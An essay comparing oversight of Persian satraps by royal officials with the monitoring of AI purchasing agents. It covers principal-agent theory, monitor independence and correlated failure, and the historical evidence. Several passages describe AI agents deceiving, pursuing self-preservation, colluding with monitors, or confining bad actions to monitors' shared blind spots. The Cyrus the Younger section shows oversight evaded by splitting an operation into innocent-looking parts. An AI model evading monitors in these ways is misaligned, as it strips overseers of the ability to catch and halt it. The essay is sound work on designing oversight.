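# Separate reporting lines in the Persian satrapy as a model for monitoring AI agents

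## Delegated authority and what makes a monitor independent

A satrap governed a province or a people for the king of Persia. Under the Achaemenid dynasty (about 550 to 330 BCE), the satrap at Sardis, in what is now western Turkey, collected tribute, settled disputes and dealt with the Greek cities of the coast. The royal court at Susa was about three months away on foot, and the king saw none of this work himself.

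An AI purchasing agent works out of sight for a different reason. Companies use one so that their employees don't have to follow every step. In November 2026, Amazon began letting companies give these agents a budget to buy software on AWS Marketplace. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, gives the example of an agent that is building a website and needs a sign-in service. If the company's rules allow it, the agent can choose a vendor and pay before any employee reviews the choice.

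Histories of Persia commonly say that four officials worked beside the satrap but answered only to the king: a secretary, a treasurer, a garrison commander and a visiting inspector. How much of this arrangement really existed, and why do such arrangements work or fail? Can people who delegate authority to AI agents set up monitors that share neither the agent's sources of information nor its incentives?

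This report's analogy between satraps and AI agents can suggest arrangements worth trying, but only tests of AI monitors can show whether those arrangements work.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call whoever delegates authority and bears the result the principal, and whoever acts with that authority the agent. The satrap is the king's agent, and the purchasing program is the agent of the software-buying company. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more about the work than the principal does and may be pursuing a different goal.

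Before an appointment, a candidate knows their own faults better than the employer does, and economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. After the appointment, the employer cannot see what the employee does all day, which creates the problem called moral hazard. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply both terms to AI models that assign work to one another. They use "agency loss" for the difference between the outcome the principal intended and the one the agent delivers.

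Their example of moral hazard is a gold mine. The owner can see whether the mine yields $2,000 or $500, but not how hard the worker tries. Hard work gives a two-in-three chance of the better result, and idling gives a one-in-three chance. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to make the effort, so the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good result and nothing for a bad one, hard work raises the worker's expected pay from about $33 to about $67. If that increase makes the effort worthwhile to the worker, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 without anyone having to watch the worker.

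The bonus works because the worker wants money. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines what economics and law can contribute to the control of AI. Kolt points out that models do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison sentences would not obviously deter them. A developer could make a model value money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

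Agency law governs people who act on another's behalf. It requires agents to stay within the authority they are given, to be loyal, and to tell the principal facts that the principal would wish to know. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard 2006 summary of American law, does not count computer programs as agents "at present" and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore borrows the law's concepts without asking how courts would apply them to software. Even as a concept, the duty to disclose is hard to apply to AI models, because researchers have no settled way to establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that accurately. Since rewards and penalties are weaker and disclosure is uncertain, principals have to rely more on monitoring.

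These writers differ in emphasis on whether an AI agent pursues goals other than its principal's at all. Rauba and colleagues stress goals that models acquire for themselves, such as self-preservation. Kolt accepts that models can deceive but holds that the problem is often a lack of competence. A principal needs a monitor on either view, though perhaps not the same one, because an agent with something to hide has reason to act badly where the monitor does not look, whereas an incompetent agent does not choose where its mistakes occur.

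### What people let AI agents do

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as making payments or changing code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, gives a similar definition. A chatbot that only recommends a vendor is not an agent, but a program that pays the vendor is.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it carries them out. A purchasing agent may be authorized to buy only office software, yet do so without asking anyone. A spending limit alone does not define authority. An agent can stay within the limit on a corporate card and still exceed its authority to buy, according to the trade publication PYMNTS in *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules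 to the Test* (2026).

In late 2026, people give AI agents considerable but uneven authority. Among the software developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 53% gave coding agents high autonomy for testing, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. Autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, so how closely an agent is supervised depends a good deal on which developer it works for.

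People tend to decide what to do and let agents decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. In software buying, AWS lets customers choose how much to delegate. The head of AWS Marketplace told Shao that customers may let agents buy some categories of product "100% independently". An executive at Vanta, a compliance company, expects agents to take over small, frequent purchases entirely and people to stay involved in deals of seven figures or more.

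A company can also remove its existing checks by accident. In a traditional finance department, one employee requests a purchase, another approves it and a third pays. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, procurement and payments can combine these controls under a single identity.

### Three properties of a monitor

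A monitor is a person, model or program that checks what an agent does and reports or rules on it. Its reporting line is the route its findings take to the principal. The protection a monitor gives depends on whether it has independent information, independent incentives and the power to halt the agent. It can have any one of these without the others.

Independence of information means that the monitor relies on evidence that the agent neither writes nor selects. Drata, another compliance company, offers an agent that checks a software vendor's security documents against the buyer's requirements, which may number 50 or 60. For each conclusion, Shao reports, the agent quotes the exact supporting passage so that a reviewer can check its work. The agent chooses these passages, though it doesn't write them, so a reviewer who reads only the quotations can catch a misreading but will miss a contrary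 sentence that the agent left out. To find that sentence, the reviewer needs the whole document, preferably straight from the vendor.

Independence of incentives means that the monitor gains nothing when the agent's faults stay hidden. An inspector whom the satrap can promote fails this test, as does a manager whose bonus depends on how quickly the agent's purchases go through. Money does not motivate a model, so an AI monitor's independence depends on what its developers trained it to achieve and on what the people who chose it, and can replace it, stand to gain. A marketplace that offered to check its customers' purchases, for example, would have an interest in the sales. The extreme case is collusion, in which the monitor and the agent cooperate to hide something from the principal.

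The power to halt is the ability to stop an agent without its cooperation. Kolt observes that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them. A principal can revoke a human agent's authority, but stopping an AI agent may be expensive if a lot depends on it, or difficult if it can resist. Kolt also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. Halting a purchasing agent might mean cancelling its card, which someone would have to do before the payment goes through.

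Judging by Anthropic's figures from late 2025 and early 2026, most agent actions leave room for correction. Only 0.8% of the actions the company examined appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. However, the independence of this information is limited because Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

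A monitor can have some of these properties and lack others. A developer who approves each command before Claude Code runs it can halt the agent and has no reason to hide its mistakes, but she lacks independent information if she judges each command by the agent's own explanation. Many users stop approving each command as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving to watching. An outside auditor who has the bank's records and is paid by the principal is well informed and has no stake in concealment, but cannot stop a payment.

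### What a monitor has to know

A monitor who knows nothing about the agent's work is independent but cannot judge the agent's actions. To check the agent's choice of a sign-in service, for example, a monitor has to know what the website is for, what the company requires of its vendors and how much the agent may spend. Principals often lack this knowledge. As Kolt notes, many appoint an agent because they lack the skill to do the work themselves, which also leaves them unable to check it fully.

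Giving the monitor everything the agent saw is a poor remedy. Rauba and colleagues argue that full observation is too demanding, since monitoring stops being practical if a person needs longer to inspect the work than to do it. A supervising model can spend longer reading, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information in long inputs. Even with unlimited time, a monitor that reads the same documents as the agent can make the same mistake. If a forged invoice deceived the agent, it may well deceive a monitor that rereads it, but the monitor has a better chance of catching the forgery if it checks the vendor's published prices or the company's record of what it ordered.

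The monitor should therefore understand the task as well as it can and have at least one evidence source that does not pass through the agent. An evidence source is a record against which the monitor can check an action.

### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose that two monitors check the same actions and either can stop a bad one. If each misses a fraction p of the bad actions and their misses are unrelated, both miss p² of them. Monitors that rely on the same evidence are likely to do worse, because they tend to miss the same cases. When several monitors are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce, this is called correlated failure.

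The correlation r measures the overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two monitors always miss the same actions. To see its effect, score each monitor 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of such a score is p(1−p), so the covariance of the two scores is r·p(1−p). The chance that both monitors miss is the product of their separate chances plus that covariance:

both miss = p² + r·p(1−p)

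With p = 0.1, so that each monitor alone misses one bad action in ten, the results are as follows.

| Correlation r | Share of bad actions that both miss | Second monitor's miss rate on actions the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 1, the second monitor adds expense but catches nothing that the first misses. At r = 0.5, it still stops nearly half of what the first misses, but the share of bad actions that gets past both monitors is more than five times the 1% obtained by multiplying 10% by 10%.

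The formula also shows where a principal should spend effort. Two monitors with p = 0.1 and r = 0.5 have a joint miss rate of 5.5%. Halving each monitor's miss rate to 5% lowers the joint rate to about 2.6%, while cutting only the correlation, to 0.1, lowers it to 1.9%. A less accurate second monitor can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. If it misses 30% of bad actions but its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, the two together miss 3%.

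Independent monitors raise more false alarms (objections to correct actions) between them than monitors that make the same mistakes. If two monitors each object to 5% of correct actions and their errors are unrelated, they object to 9.75% between them, compared with 5% if their errors always coincide. Someone has to investigate the additional objections, and the delay will matter to a company that adopted AI agents for speed.

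The calculation treats r as a fixed average, which suits an agent that makes honest mistakes. An agent that finds a blind spot shared by both monitors can confine its bad actions to it, and the joint miss rate then rises towards 100% whatever the average was. A principal also cannot determine r from an organisation chart. Two officials with separate titles and separate routes to the king would still miss the same theft if both relied on accounts written by the satrap's own clerks.

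## The officials beside the satrap and the evidence for them

The best-known description of the four officials comes from the American historian A. T. Olmstead. Popular accounts still repeat it, including Mark's *Ancient Persian Governors* in World History Encyclopedia. In Olmstead's version, the three resident officials reported directly to the king, and the inspector, or "king's eye", visited once a year. Mark credits the scheme to Cyrus the Great, who founded the empire, and writes that Darius I (522–486 BCE) kept it when he reorganised the provinces.

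The evidence for these officials is scattered. The evidence for the secretary is a story in Herodotus's *Histories*, a Greek work of the fifth century BCE. Xenophon, an Athenian soldier, describes the garrison commander and the inspector in his *Cyropaedia*, a life of Cyrus the Great written about a century and a half after Cyrus died. Most of what historians know about treasurers comes from clay tablets and other inscribed objects.

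Xenophon saw part of the empire in 401 BCE, when he joined the Greek mercenaries of Cyrus the Younger, a prince who was marching against his brother the king. But much of the *Cyropaedia* reads like a historical novel. Its hero gains the kingdom of Media by marriage and dies of old age in bed, and few historians prefer this story to the one in Herodotus. In Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Xenophon*, Christopher Tuplin recommends trusting the plot least and the remarks about what Persians do "even now" most, since Xenophon had no reason to get these remarks wrong on purpose. Descriptions of institutions without such a remark fall in between, because Xenophon may have altered them to illustrate a point about leadership.

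Xenophon makes a remark of this kind about both the garrison commanders and the inspector's yearly tour, but not about Cyrus's motives and speeches, so those may well be his own thinking about how a king should control a governor.

The table separates each post, which may be well attested, from the official's independence of the satrap, which is usually harder to establish.

| Official | Who appointed him | What he could see | What he could do | How good the evidence is |
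|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Uncertain, though Herodotus calls such scribes "royal" | The satrap's letters and the king's | Read out royal orders and write the satrap's | Good for the post, thin for a separate report to the king |
| Garrison commander | The king | The country around his fort | Hold the citadel against a rebel, denounce a negligent governor | Good for royal appointment, doubtful for independence in daily business |
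| Treasurer | Rarely clear | Silver, goods and rations in store | Count them, move them and pay them out | Very good for the post, almost none for independence |
| Inspector | The king, by implication | Taxes, farming and defence during a visit | Put matters right with an army, or report to the king | Fair for the yearly tour, poor for a single "king's eye" |

### The secretary

Herodotus mentions the scribes in passing, in his story about Oroetes, the governor at Sardis. A Persian named Bagaeus arrives there with letters under Darius's seal and hands them one at a time to a royal scribe, who reads them aloud. The last letter orders the guards to kill Oroetes. Herodotus explains that all the king's governors have such scribes, but he does not suggest that this one had been writing to the king about Oroetes.

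Muhammad Dandamayev, in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Courts and Courtiers i. In the Median and Achaemenid periods*, gives these secretaries a much larger role. He describes them as emissaries whom the court attached to each satrap, and as the main administrative link between the court and the provinces. He writes that they were independent of the satrap and reported seditious words and acts directly to the king. The only ancient text he cites for them is this passage of Herodotus, which supports the scribes' existence and royal title, but their secret reporting is an inference.

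The letters of Arshama, who governed Egypt in the second half of the fifth century BCE, provide evidence of how scribes worked. Tuplin's *An Introduction to Arshama* lists 54 texts that certainly or possibly refer to him. The largest group consists of letters in Aramaic, the empire's administrative language, and these are mostly about his private estates and the bailiffs who ran them. Six of these letters end with a note that one man "knows this order" and another "is the scribe". A similar note appears on an official order of 411 BCE about repairing a boat. Scribes therefore recorded the province's business and the satrap's private business in much the same way.

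The estate letters do not rule out that a scribe informed on Arshama, because they may come from his bailiffs' files, whereas a secret report would have gone to the court. The letters do show whose orders the scribes put into writing, as does a damaged letter of 427 BCE, which Moore and Rogers (2025) translate in *Pap. Cairo EM JdE 43466*. In it, heralds, judges and the scribes of two districts reply to Arshama about an order to send a "share" of something, kind by kind and month by month. These scribes ranked below the satrap's own secretary and answered to the satrap.

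Historians can be confident that satraps had scribes, but much less confident that the scribes watched the satraps for the king. Even a scribe loyal to the king would have known mainly what passed through the satrap's correspondence, so he would have been well placed to notice an odd order but unlikely to learn of a bribe.

### The garrison commander

In Xenophon's account, Cyrus decides before he sends out any satraps that the commanders of the citadels, and of the guards elsewhere in the country, will answer to him alone. He does this so that a satrap who relies on his wealth or his men to refuse obedience will meet opposition inside his own province at once.

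Cyrus also decides to tell the satraps about this condition before they take office. He expects them to accept it more readily then, whereas a man who discovered it later might think that the king distrusted him personally. The speech that follows is less candid than this suggests, because Cyrus does not mention rebellion and the satraps have to work out the reason for the rule themselves. He tells his officers that the garrison commanders are already in place, have done their duty and have orders to attend to nothing but the forts. He will therefore leave them there and send satraps to govern the people, receive the tribute and pay the militia. He picks the satraps from among the friends who are eager to go on these terms.

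A commander ordered to attend only to his fort can resist a rebel but has little reason to investigate a governor. Xenophon's *Economics*, usually called the *Oeconomicus*, gives the commander a larger role. In this dialogue about running an estate, Socrates holds up the Persian king as a model of attention to both farming and war. He says that one class of officers governs the inhabitants and collects the tribute, while another commands the troops. If a commander fails to protect the country, the civil governor denounces him because people cannot work the farms. If the land lies idle even though the commander has kept the peace, the commander denounces the governor.

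This check relies on each man's interest in his own job. Farms that produce little cannot feed a garrison, so the commander suffers from the governor's neglect and gains by exposing it. He can see from his walls whether anyone is working the fields, so he does not need access to the governor's accounts. The king reviews the troops near him in person every year and sends trusted agents to review the rest. He gives promotion and money to commanders who parade their full numbers, and dismisses those who neglect their garrisons or profit from them.

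Socrates then adds that wherever there is a satrap, the satrap attends to both matters. This removes much of the check, because two officials who accuse each other then have a common superior in the province, who may prefer to settle the quarrel without involving the king. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the *Cyropaedia*, where the garrisons answer only to the king. Xenophon may have meant that the satrap bore general responsibility while the king kept control of the appointments, but he does not explain.

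The garrison is financially dependent in both works. In the *Cyropaedia*, paying the militia is one of the satrap's duties, and in the *Economics* a governor supplies the citadel garrisons with their maintenance. A satrap who planned to rebel could begin by withholding this support. Xenophon's Cyrus also tells satraps to raise their own cavalry and charioteers, and promises honours to whoever has the most for his means. This rewards them for building up forces that a garrison might one day have to resist.

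The Egyptian documents show a satrap giving orders to soldiers on private business. In one letter, Arshama tells a man named Armapiya and his troop to obey Psamshek, the bailiff of Arshama's estates. Tuplin suggests that some officers may have resisted this mixing of public and private affairs, which would explain why the satrap had to write. Armapiya need not have commanded a citadel, so the letter does not directly contradict Xenophon. At Elephantine, a fortress on an island in the Nile near Egypt's southern border, the local governor, Vidranga, had previously commanded the garrison, and his son succeeded him in that command, according to van der Toorn (2018) in *Previously, at Elephantine*. The king may have approved both appointments, but a son was unlikely to denounce his father for letting the land lie idle.

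Of the four officials, the garrison commander has the strongest evidence for a formal reporting line to the king. Xenophon writes that in his own day the king still appointed these officers and kept them on his own list. Tuplin argues that Xenophon had no need to mention Persia in the *Economics* unless he believed what he wrote, and that historians who trust that passage should therefore give the *Cyropaedia* "the benefit of many doubts".

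### The treasurer

The treasurer is the best documented of the four officials, but the case for his independence is the weakest. Matthew Stolper collects the evidence in *Ganzabara*, an Encyclopaedia Iranica entry named after the Iranian word for the office. The fullest records are clay tablets from Persepolis, in southwestern Iran, where four men held the title in turn between 490 and 459 BCE. These treasurers paid workers silver to replace part of their rations, and set the rations of stonemasons, metalsmiths and shepherds. Their predecessors assigned workers, often hundreds at a time, to at least nineteen treasuries in the surrounding region.

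The Persepolis treasurers sometimes acted on the king's orders and sometimes on those of a superior whom the tablets do not clearly identify, perhaps the chief administrator of the region. It is also hard to generalise from Persepolis because it lay in the Persian homeland, which never had a satrap according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Achaemenid Dynasty ii. The empire*, by Rüdiger Schmitt. A treasurer who dealt directly with the king there may have done so because the king governed the region himself.

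Further east, in Arachosia (the region around modern Kandahar), officials wrote their names and titles on stone mortars, pestles and plates. Stolper counts two successive treasurers and at least seven sub-treasurers, at three or more fortresses. The inscriptions show a hierarchy of treasuries, but not whether the satrap headed it. Legal texts from Babylon under Darius I are no more helpful, since they record the business affairs of a treasurer named Bagasaru but not his official work.

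The closest evidence for a direct line between the king and provincial treasurers is in the Bible. The Book of Ezra quotes an order from Artaxerxes telling all the treasurers west of the Euphrates to help rebuild the temple in Jerusalem, and Stolper considers the administrative situation behind it at least plausible. But the treasurers send no report on their satrap in return. In Ezra, Cyrus also orders a treasurer to count the vessels that Nebuchadnezzar had taken from the temple and record their transfer. Such a count would help anyone checking a governor, provided that the governor did not control the people who made it.

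Satraps seem to have controlled much of the money. Several historians, including Pierre Briant, have considered whether the empire had a fiscal administration separate from its satraps. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Achaemenid Satrapies* rejects this idea, on the grounds that satraps themselves were responsible for assessing, collecting and transporting taxes. A treasurer who recorded what the satrap delivered could have caught theft from the storehouse, but he could not have told from his own books how much the satrap had collected from the farmers and kept.

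The separation of offices had also broken down in at least one important city by the end of the empire. When Alexander the Great reached Babylon in 331 BCE, the treasurer, Bagophanes, also controlled the citadel, combining two posts that Olmstead's scheme separates, treasurer and garrison commander. Bagophanes and the governor, Mazaeus, cooperated in opening the city to Alexander. The empire's collapse was a severe test of anyone's loyalty, but an independent commander was supposed to prevent this kind of joint betrayal.

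### The inspector and the king's informants

Xenophon writes that every year a man tours the provinces with an army, helping satraps who need it and humbling any who are growing rebellious. If a satrap has neglected the taxes, the safety of the inhabitants or the farmland, the man tries to put things right. If he cannot, he reports to the king, who deals with the offender. Xenophon says the practice continues in his own time but leaves open whether Cyrus began it. That caution makes the passage more believable, since elsewhere he credits Cyrus with a great deal.

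This visitor comes closer than any of the resident officials to having all three properties of a good monitor. He looks at the fields himself, he owes his position to the king, and he brings enough soldiers to act on what he finds. But he comes only once a year, and his arrival is seldom a surprise, because word goes ahead that the king's son, the king's brother or "the king's eye" is on the way. Sometimes nobody comes, because the king has ordered the travellers to turn back. A rumour may keep a satrap honest for a while, but it also gives him time to hide what he can. Schmitt, who accepts the inspections as historical, describes the visits in Encyclopaedia Iranica as unexpected, which is hard to reconcile with the rumours in Xenophon.

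Athenians certainly knew the title "king's eye", but Schmitt points out that no Iranian source contains it or anything like it. *Eye of the King*, a page on the ancient history website Livius, recounts that Aristophanes put such an official on stage in a comedy of 425 BCE and that Herodotus has one at the court of the Medes, before the Persian empire existed. The page presents the Eye as a regular imperial inspector and suggests a Persian name for him, which it labels hypothetical.

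In an earlier chapter of the *Cyropaedia*, Xenophon denies that the king chose one man to be his eye, and gives three reasons. One man would see and hear only a little. Appointing him would amount to telling everyone else to pay no attention. And if people knew who the eye was, they would beware of him.

More inspectors would solve the problem of coverage, but a satrap could still behave well in front of known inspectors, and everyone else might be even less willing to speak up. Xenophon's argument therefore applies to a known corps of inspectors as much as to a single one, which makes it odd that he goes on to describe the yearly tour with approval. The two passages are compatible if the tour dealt with problems anyone could see, such as idle farmland, while the king learned about disloyalty in other ways.

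His alternative is to reward informants. Cyrus gave presents and honours to people who brought him useful information, and the king listened to anyone who claimed to have seen or heard something that mattered. Many people therefore watched for things to report. Since nobody could tell which of his companions might report him, everybody behaved as though the king were present.

Xenophon does not consider that rewarding interesting news gives informants a reason to exaggerate or invent it, or that a courtier could use the same channel to ruin a rival. The king would then have had to investigate every accusation or risk punishing loyal governors. The effect Xenophon describes is also narrower than that of an inspection. He says people became afraid to speak ill of the king or to harm him, but a satrap could let farmland go to waste without doing either.

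There is good reason to suspect that the passage is idealised. It comes from a chapter praising Cyrus's generosity, and it ends by admiring his policy of returning large favours for small ones. The account of a king who kept his subjects honest by being kind to informants may have been shaped to fit that lesson. Dandamayev nevertheless accepts that the king's "eyes" and "ears" kept provincial governments under constant supervision, although his main ancient source for them is this same passage.

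A papyrus from Elephantine does offer some support. It contains an Aramaic word that Schmitt derives from the Old Persian for "listener". It is part of a petition from the island's Jewish community to an official whose name is lost. In the translation by DEAPS, an online edition of such texts at Ohio State University, the petitioners complain that while Arshama was away visiting the king, the priests of the Egyptian god Khnub gave silver and goods to Vidranga, the local governor. With his agreement, the priests then demolished part of the royal barley store and stopped up the well that supplied the garrison. The petitioners write that the official will find this to be true if he asks the "judges, police and hearers" of the province.

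These hearers were real officials, but they were little like Xenophon's anonymous informants. The petitioners know they exist, list them alongside judges and police, and expect them to answer an official's questions. The surviving lines mention no report to the king. If the hearers had reported the bribe on their own initiative, the victims would have had less need to petition for an inquiry. Another broken letter from the period, also in the DEAPS edition, mentions an "investigator" shortly before a payment of twelve silver staters, but too much is missing to tell whether the two were connected.

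### Satraps and their rivals

If the resident officials were less independent than Olmstead thought, something else must have held the empire together for two centuries. King (2025), in *How to Rule an Ancient Empire*, looks for the explanation in the satraps' own interests. The article introduces his book *The House of the Satrap*. "House" is his translation of the satraps' word for everything and everyone at their disposal: relatives, friends, servants, slaves, farms and money. Kings chose satraps from among their own relatives, in-laws and old friends. A satrap governed through his house, feeding workers from his farms and paying soldiers with his money, and he kept a share of the taxes. The king was content as long as the taxes arrived and the province stayed quiet.

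Under this system the king judges a satrap mostly by results, much as the mine owner in the earlier example judges a worker by what the mine yields. Some of the pressure on a satrap comes from other satraps. *The house of the satrap* (2026), a review of King's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, explains that King describes the empire as using the greed and rivalry of satraps for its own purposes. A neighbouring satrap who wants the king's favour has a reason to notice a satrap's failures and, unlike a scribe in the satrap's office, has his own sources of information.

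The reviewer admires the book but is not convinced that rivalry was a system. Two satraps in western Anatolia, Pharnabazus and Tissaphernes, visibly competed when both were pursuing the same royal policy. It is less clear whether satraps elsewhere regularly did so. King connects competition with a shifting ranking of satraps, and the reviewer wants evidence that the ranking shifted. He also thinks that King underestimates how far the Persian king could intervene. When a matter was politically sensitive, satraps made a point of showing that they could not act alone.

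The reviewer also objects that King never addresses which staff a new satrap brought with him and which were already there. This bears directly on the four officials, because Olmstead's scheme requires at least a secretary, a treasurer and a commander whose positions did not depend on the new satrap. King's model suggests that a satrap brought many of his own people. The Persepolis tablets name hundreds of functionaries, from the deputy of the chief administrator, Parnakka, down to supply officers, but King does not say which of them belonged to Parnakka's house. The only staff he explicitly places there are a travelling entourage and 300 scribes. If he is right about the scribes, the secretary was the official least likely to be independent.

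Reports also had to reach the king. Xenophon describes a royal post with stations a day's hard ride apart, where fresh horses and riders waited to take letters onward, sometimes through the night. The tablets confirm that the state ran a similar system. *The House of the Satrap and the Making of the Achaemenid Persian Empire*, King's doctoral dissertation (2021), describes travellers who drew rations at Kabaš, a small settlement near Persepolis, in 498/7 BCE, including a mounted messenger riding quickly to Media. But King also counts the upkeep of the roads among a satrap's most important duties, and in Egypt Arshama could authorise journeys into and out of the country. An official who wanted to denounce his satrap might therefore have had to send the letter along a road the satrap maintained, with a messenger who needed the satrap's permission to travel. The reviewer doubts that the supply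 stations generally belonged to satraps' houses, so this danger may have varied between provinces.

People with a grievance could appeal to officials other than their own governors. In November 407 BCE, three years after the attack on their temple, the Jewish priests of Elephantine wrote to Bagohi, the governor of Judah. Their account, translated in the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Dear Jerusalem*, begins with Arshama's absence and the agreement between Vidranga and the priests of Khnub. Bagohi had no authority in Egypt, but they asked him to intercede so that they could rebuild the temple. Tuplin lists a later memorandum authorising the work.

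## Oroetes and Cyrus the Younger: two governors who defied the king

A king who learned that a satrap was disloyal still had to remove him, and the satrap had soldiers. Two governors at Sardis put Persian kings in this position about 120 years apart. Darius I removed Oroetes around 520 BCE without sending an army. Cyrus the Younger recruited thousands of mercenaries in a region full of royal officials and rival satraps, and in 401 BCE he marched them into Babylonia to overthrow his brother, Artaxerxes II.

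### Bagaeus and the sealed letters

Oroetes governed Lydia, Phrygia and Ionia, a large part of western Anatolia. After King Cambyses died in 522 BCE, Darius killed a usurper and took the throne, and most of the provinces revolted. According to Herodotus, Oroetes gave the Persians no help during the crisis and used the confusion to kill Mitrobates, the governor of neighbouring Dascyleium, along with Mitrobates's son. When Darius sent him an unwelcome message, Oroetes had the messenger ambushed on his way home and hid the bodies of the man and his horse.

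Hiding them did him little good. Darius could notice that a messenger had not come back, and he later told an assembly of leading Persians that Oroetes was killing the men sent to recall him. Herodotus does not explain how Darius learned of the other murders and mentions no official who informed on Oroetes.

Darius knew enough to condemn Oroetes but had no safe way to remove him. Oroetes had a guard of a thousand Persian spearmen, the empire was still unsettled, and Darius had only recently taken power. Darius asked the assembly for someone who would capture or kill Oroetes by cunning. Thirty men volunteered, and Bagaeus won the draw.

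Bagaeus prepared letters on many subjects under Darius's seal. At Sardis, as Herodotus tells it, he watched the guards while the royal scribe read the letters out one at a time in front of Oroetes. The guards showed respect for the rolls and even more for the words. Bagaeus then handed the scribe a letter in which Darius forbade the Persians to guard Oroetes, and they lowered their spears. Once they had obeyed, he handed over the last letter, in which Darius ordered the Persians in Sardis to kill Oroetes. The guards drew their scimitars and killed him at once.

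Bagaeus did not have to fight Oroetes' thousand guards, because they regarded the king as their real master. The seal gave them reason to believe the orders came from Darius. The scribe held a royal office and read the letters aloud, so Oroetes had no chance to suppress them or give his men his own version. All the guards in the room heard each order at the same time and could see the others obeying it.

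The sequence of letters limited the risk. If the guards had shown no respect for the harmless ones, Bagaeus could have gone home, leaving Oroetes with no proof of a plot. The order to stop guarding Oroetes was more dangerous to read out, but the guards could obey it by doing nothing. By the time Bagaeus gave the order to kill Oroetes, they had already sided with the king in front of Oroetes, who would otherwise have punished them.

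A company can halt a purchasing agent in the same way if the bank that issued the agent's card takes instructions only from the company. The company can test this arrangement by having the bank refuse one small payment, long before an emergency requires cancelling the card.

The weakness of the method at Sardis was that the guards trusted the king's seal and checked nothing else. Anyone who obtained the seal could have killed a loyal satrap in the same way. Livius suggests that Bagaeus may have succeeded Oroetes as governor, in which case he gained a province by using the seal.

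Historians cannot check much of this story. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oroites* notes that Herodotus is practically the only source for Oroetes and that the chronology is disputed. Darius's own account of the revolts, the Behistun inscription, names several rebel kings but not Oroetes. Herodotus also presents the killing as retribution for the murder of Polycrates, the Greek ruler of Samos, although Darius had little reason to avenge an ally of Persia's enemies. In the story's favour, Livius points out that the last letter is worded much like genuine Persian royal texts. A Greek storyteller could have learned that wording, however, so the resemblance makes the letter believable but does not show that anyone read it out at Sardis.

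### Cyrus the Younger and his neighbours

The main account of the later revolt is Xenophon's *Anabasis*, a history of the expedition. Cyrus was the younger son of Darius II, who had made him satrap and military commander in western Anatolia. When Darius died and Artaxerxes became king, Tissaphernes, a neighbouring satrap, accused Cyrus of plotting against his brother. Artaxerxes arrested Cyrus and meant to execute him, but their mother, Parysatis, persuaded him to send Cyrus back to his province. Cyrus went home resolved never to be in his brother's power again and, if possible, to take the throne. Xenophon calls the accusation false. If he is right, it helped to cause a rebellion that Cyrus had not been planning.

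The king did take precautions. *The Outbreak of the Rebellion of Cyrus the Younger* (Rop, 2019) describes how Artaxerxes cut his brother Cyrus's funds, took away his supreme command and gave the Greek cities of Ionia to Tissaphernes. Tissaphernes governed Caria to the south of Cyrus, and Pharnabazus governed Hellespontine Phrygia to the north. Orontas, a relative of the king, held the citadel of Sardis. Cyrus therefore had three potential monitors nearby who did not owe their positions to him.

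Cyrus dealt with Orontas early. Orontas held the citadel against him for a while, then gave in and swore friendship. Rop thinks the citadel probably housed the satrap's treasury, so a commander loyal to the king would have made it hard to hide payments to foreign soldiers. Cyrus probably replaced Orontas with Xenias, a Greek who had led his bodyguard. Orontas may have had the king's authority, but he was not strong enough to use it, and royal help could not have reached him in time. Rop also doubts that the king would have ordered the neighbouring satraps to attack, since that could have turned a quarrel about one fortress into a major revolt.

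Visitors from the court were no more effective. Cyrus treated them so well, Xenophon writes, that they went home more devoted to him than to the king. They could still observe Cyrus for themselves and report to the king, but they had lost the independent incentives that would have made them useful.

Cyrus then divided his recruiting so that each part had an ordinary explanation:

- His garrison commanders in the Ionian cities enlisted Greek soldiers, supposedly because Tissaphernes had designs on those cities.
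- Clearchus, a Spartan exile, received 10,000 gold darics and raised an army that fought the Thracians across the Hellespont.
- Aristippus of Thessaly asked for three months' pay for 2,000 mercenaries to use against his opponents at home. Cyrus gave him six months' pay for 4,000, and asked him not to make peace without consulting him.
- Proxenus of Boeotia brought men for a campaign against the Pisidians, who were supposedly troubling Cyrus's province.

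Someone watching any one of these forces would have seen a local quarrel. Only a person who could count the soldiers across all of them and trace the money back to Sardis would have recognized the pattern.

The quarrel with Tissaphernes was real, which made it a good cover. Most of the Ionian cities had gone over to Cyrus, and he was besieging Miletus, the one Tissaphernes still held. Cyrus wrote to the king to ask for the cities and regularly sent him the tribute from those he had taken. Artaxerxes concluded that his brother was spending money on soldiers to fight Tissaphernes, and did not mind.

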